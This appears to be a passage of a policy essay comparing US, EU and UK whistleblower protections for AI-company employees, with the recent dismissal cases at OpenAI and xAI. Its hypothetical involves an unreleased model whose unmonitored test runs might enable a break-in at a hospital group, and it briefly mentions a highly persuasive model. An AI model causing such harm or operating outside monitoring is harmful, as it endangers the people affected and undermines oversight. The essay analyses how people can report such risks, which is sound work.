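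This approach would work well at AI companies, because an employee who wrongly believes her contract forbids reporting may never report. But the rule covers only communications with the SEC about possible securities violations, so it doesn't give her a right to tell a biosecurity official that the company's biology tests are worthless.

Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. An award of that size could make up for some lost equity, but a few very large awards raise the average, and most people who send tips get nothing.

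The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects a person from liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers are supposed to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If they don't, they can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee in a federal trade-secret case.

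The immunity blocks a claim over the secret, but it doesn't stop the company from firing the employee or excuse breaking into a system to get the files. She may also have to prove that she qualifies. When the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had carried boxes of documents out of its offices, he argued that he had given them to his lawyer to report wrongdoing. In 2016 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case on that ground, because it didn't yet know what the documents contained or what he planned to do with them.

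For the hospital example, the most important condition is that the researcher must suspect a violation of law. If the danger is entirely legal, the immunity doesn't cover sending technical secrets about it to a regulator. She should probably leave those secrets out and send only the number of unmonitored runs and an account of what might go wrong.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who learn of breaches of EU law through their work, including contractors and former staff. Since August 2026, it has covered breaches of the AI Act. Employees can report to the AI Office through a secure online tool, which opened in late 2025, according to Transformer.

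The Directive is more generous than American law in several ways. If an employee reports a breach and is then treated badly, the employer has to prove that it had another justification. She isn't liable for how she obtained the information unless getting it was a separate crime. The Directive also protects her if she goes public in an emergency, or after officials have failed to act by the deadline, which is usually three months.

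The Directive still requires a breach. Its definition includes conduct that technically complies with the rules but defeats their purpose, which could help someone whose company monitors only the runs it has to report. But the AI Act's duties mainly concern models on the European market, so the researcher would have trouble applying them to a model her company hasn't released. If she works in California for an American company, she would probably have trouble using the Directive at all.

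Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Directive's protections and relies on its own 1998 law, although Transformer suggests that many of those protections still apply there. The British law suits the hospital example unusually well. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show that somebody's health or safety is in danger or is likely to be. It applies even if only one person is at risk and the danger doesn't come from illegal conduct.

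British law applies a stricter test the further outside the company a worker reports. To tell her employer, she needs only that reasonable belief. To tell an official on a list of approved recipients, she must also reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and that the subject is within the official's remit. The list wasn't designed for frontier AI. Her best choice on it might be the Health and Safety Executive, which accepts reports of dangers to the public arising from people's work.

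The law can also protect her if she goes to a newspaper, but the conditions are stricter. She must not be acting for personal gain, and her decision must be reasonable in all the circumstances. Normally she must also have already reported the problem to her employer or an approved official, or have good reason to fear that she would be punished or that evidence would be concealed. A tribunal would consider how serious the danger was and what the company did about any earlier report.

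Staff at Google DeepMind in London can rely on this law whatever their contracts say, because a contract term that forbids a protected disclosure has no effect. If the company dismisses a worker for making one, her compensation has no upper limit. She can also ask a tribunal, within seven days of the dismissal, to keep her salary going until it hears the case. But it is hard to predict whether a tribunal will agree that going to a newspaper was reasonable.

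### The proposals in Congress

Congress has often protected whistleblowers one industry at a time. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* gives nuclear power in 1978 and, later, the airlines as examples. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect whistleblowers in AI, using the airline law's procedure and burden of proof. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, introduced the bill in May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans.

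The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could go to their managers, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress with three kinds of information:

- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a security lapse that could let somebody steal advanced AI technology
- a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security

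An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay and compensation for other losses. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" already appears in the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have never taken it to require a catastrophe. The danger must still be definite, and Bullock and Arnold think the bill probably wouldn't cover fears about highly speculative harms. The researcher can name the tests, count the runs and describe how a break-in might happen. A colleague who believes that superintelligence will probably kill everyone, but can't point to a particular failure at the company, would have a much weaker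 claim to protection. Iskander Haykel, an analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that it isn't clear whether "public health" covers less familiar dangers, such as an AI model that is exceptionally good at persuading people.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but strongly object to the words about failing to respond appropriately, which no other federal whistleblower law contains. The employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could point to almost any response in its defence. When the researcher first tells her manager about the gap, the company hasn't had a chance to respond, so on a strict reading she has no failure to report yet. The wording might therefore give the least protection to early warnings, which are the most useful.

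She could avoid this problem if the same gap might also let someone steal the model. The bill defines a security lapse as one that "could potentially" allow theft, and that part does not depend on how the company responds. It would be odd if the law gave an employee more protection for warning about theft than for warning that the model might hurt somebody.

The other gaps that Gitau and colleagues identify mostly concern the way AI companies work:

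- **Evaluators.** Staff of an organisation like METR aren't employees or contractors of the developer they examine, so the bill wouldn't protect them if the developer retaliated. The proposed amendment would cover anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement.
- **State law.** The bill covers violations of federal law only, but most American rules on frontier AI come from the states. Someone who reported a breach of SB 53 would have to show that it was also a danger or a security lapse.
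- **Equity.** The bill doesn't say whether lost pay includes shares, and courts disagree. Self-reported figures put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it equity. After a year out of work, double pay would come to about $1.1 million with the equity and half that without it.
- **Visas.** Many AI researchers are foreigners whose right to stay depends on their employer. A worker on the most common visa usually has 60 days to find a new sponsor or leave, whereas the bill would make her wait up to 180 days before she could go to court.
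- **Contracts.** The bill would cancel a gag once somebody had spoken, but it wouldn't forbid companies to write one. Gitau and colleagues want a ban modelled on the SEC's rule.

They would also protect some disclosures to the public, on conditions much like Europe's. They call this unprecedented in the United States, but federal employees already have similar protection. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to take marshals off certain long flights to save on hotels, days after it had warned of a possible hijacking. The government dismissed him three years later. In 2015, almost nine years after his dismissal, the Supreme Court ruled in his favour because no statute had specifically prohibited the disclosure. Congress could therefore extend an existing American protection to AI companies, although employees may wait years for a ruling.

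Two other proposals have followed Grassley's bill. In June 2026 he and a Democratic colleague, Chris Coons, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the idea its best chance of a vote. But senators routinely propose hundreds of amendments to the defence bill, and most fail. The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower section, which Sayidali and colleagues rate below Grassley's bill. All three were still proposals when they wrote in August 2026, and any that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

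A new federal law could also take protection away. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June plan by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act. If such a law overrode SB 53's whistleblower section without replacing it, California employees would have only a general law, which doesn't cover dangers that don't break any law. New York's general law would probably survive because it isn't about AI.

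### What employers can say against these laws

Companies have said little against Grassley's bill. Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial opposition from the industry in mid-2025, and Obernolte, who has led efforts to override state AI laws, co-sponsored the House version. SB 53 met more resistance. A California State Assembly analysis lists two industry groups that opposed it and three, including the state's Chamber of Commerce, that opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. These positions were on the whole bill, most of which did not concern whistleblowers. Anthropic had earlier criticised the whistleblower section of SB 1047, even in its letter supporting that bill.

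Employers have serious arguments against broad protection. A disgruntled employee could take technical secrets to a competitor and call it a safety report. Grassley's bill addresses this risk by protecting only reports to managers and officials, but those officials include "any Member of Congress", and the 535 members' offices vary widely in how well they guard secrets. A memo listing a company's unmonitored systems would be valuable to a foreign spy, and a legislator's inbox may be easier to break into than the company's computers.

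Another objection is that an employee who expects to be fired for poor work can send a safety warning first. Gitau and colleagues' proposals would make this more tempting. They want courts to presume retaliation if a company acts against someone within 90 days of a report, as California already does under its general law, and to impose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue. One wrongly judged dismissal could then cost a company with revenue of $20 billion as much as $200 million, so managers might keep an incompetent member of the safety team.

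I think the presumption is still reasonable, because the company can rebut it with records of poor performance from before the warning, and a well-run company should have them. The proposed fine is harder to defend for a single disputed dismissal, so a court could reserve it for repeated or deliberate retaliation.

### One warning under each law

The table applies each law to the researcher's warning. The tests involve a model her company hasn't released, she reasonably fears the break-in at the hospital group, and the company has broken no law or promise. In each row, she works where that law applies.

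| Law or proposal | Report to a manager | Report to a regulator | Report to a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, the harm is too small | No | No |
| California's general law | No, nothing illegal to report | No | No |
| New York's general law | Yes | Yes, normally after telling a supervisor | No |
| US securities laws | Only if the company may have misled investors | Only if the company may have misled investors | No |
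| Federal trade-secret immunity | Doesn't apply inside the company | No, it needs a suspected violation of law | No |
| EU Directive and AI Act | Unlikely without a breach of the Act | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| UK law | Yes | Probably, if the danger is within the regulator's remit | Possibly, if she reported it first and going public was reasonable |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and the similar defence-bill amendment | Probably, once the company has failed to respond properly | Probably, on the same condition | No |

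The Great American AI Act isn't in the table because it is still a draft. The employee's protection under it would depend on whether the final text covered dangers that break no law.

Several rows would change if the company's published framework had promised to monitor these tests. California's general law would then protect a report to her manager or the Attorney General, and so would SB 53 if she counted as a covered employee. She wouldn't need to be certain that the company had broken the promise. She should therefore read the framework before she writes the memo, and mention any sentence in it that the company seems to be ignoring.

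None of these laws lists third-party evaluators among those who may receive a report. If OpenAI's October dismissals reach a court, this could matter for Tomek Korbak, who says he was dismissed over his communications with METR. According to the Associated Press, he and his two colleagues accuse the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Even if a judge believed them, they might have to show that what they did was a protected disclosure.

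### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

An employee whose warning meets every condition is protected only if she can link the warning to her punishment. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who worked on safety, in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. Landymore, summarising a Wall Street Journal report for the technology site Futurism, writes that Beiermeister had opposed the company's plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT.

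OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company denied that her departure was related to concerns she had raised there. It also said that she had "made valuable contributions", according to The Currency, which republished the start of the Journal's report.

The dates fit either account. OpenAI might have looked for a complaint against her because it wanted to get rid of a critic, or it might have received a genuine complaint that it had to act on regardless of her criticism. If OpenAI's account is true, keeping her because she had objected to a product would have been unfair to the colleague.

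A dismissal soon after a safety objection is weaker evidence of retaliation than it seems. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, and 200 of them raise a safety objection in a given quarter. If the company dismisses 20 people for unrelated reasons, on average two of them will have recently objected. If it also dismisses two people because they objected, outsiders see four similar cases and can't tell which two are retaliation.

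The company's files would be better evidence. A court would want to know when the colleague complained, who investigated, who decided to dismiss the executive and whether that person knew about her objections. It would also compare how OpenAI had treated other executives accused of the same thing. If the complaint came before her objections, OpenAI's account would be much more plausible. OpenAI has a decent reason not to publish these records, since they would expose the person who complained.

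Those questions might not arise in her case. Sexual content in a chatbot is not a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. Under California's general law, she would have to show that she had reasonable cause to believe the product would break a law, such as one that protects children. If she had only thought the product was a bad idea, the company could lawfully have dismissed her for arguing against it.

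A lawsuit can also outlast several generations of AI models. Trevor Murray, a strategist at the bank UBS, said his managers had pressed him to slant research that the law required to be independent. UBS dismissed him in 2012, saying it was cutting jobs. A jury found for him in 2017. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that he didn't have to prove that UBS had meant to retaliate, only that his complaint had contributed to his dismissal. A year later an appeals court ordered a new trial because of a phrase in the judge's instructions to the jury.

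At least one AI case has reached a court. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that the engineer sued in California, saying xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety and discriminatory bias in its chatbot, Grok. His lawyers can ask for the messages in which managers discussed him and his warnings if the case goes to trial, but those messages will probably stay private if xAI settles first.
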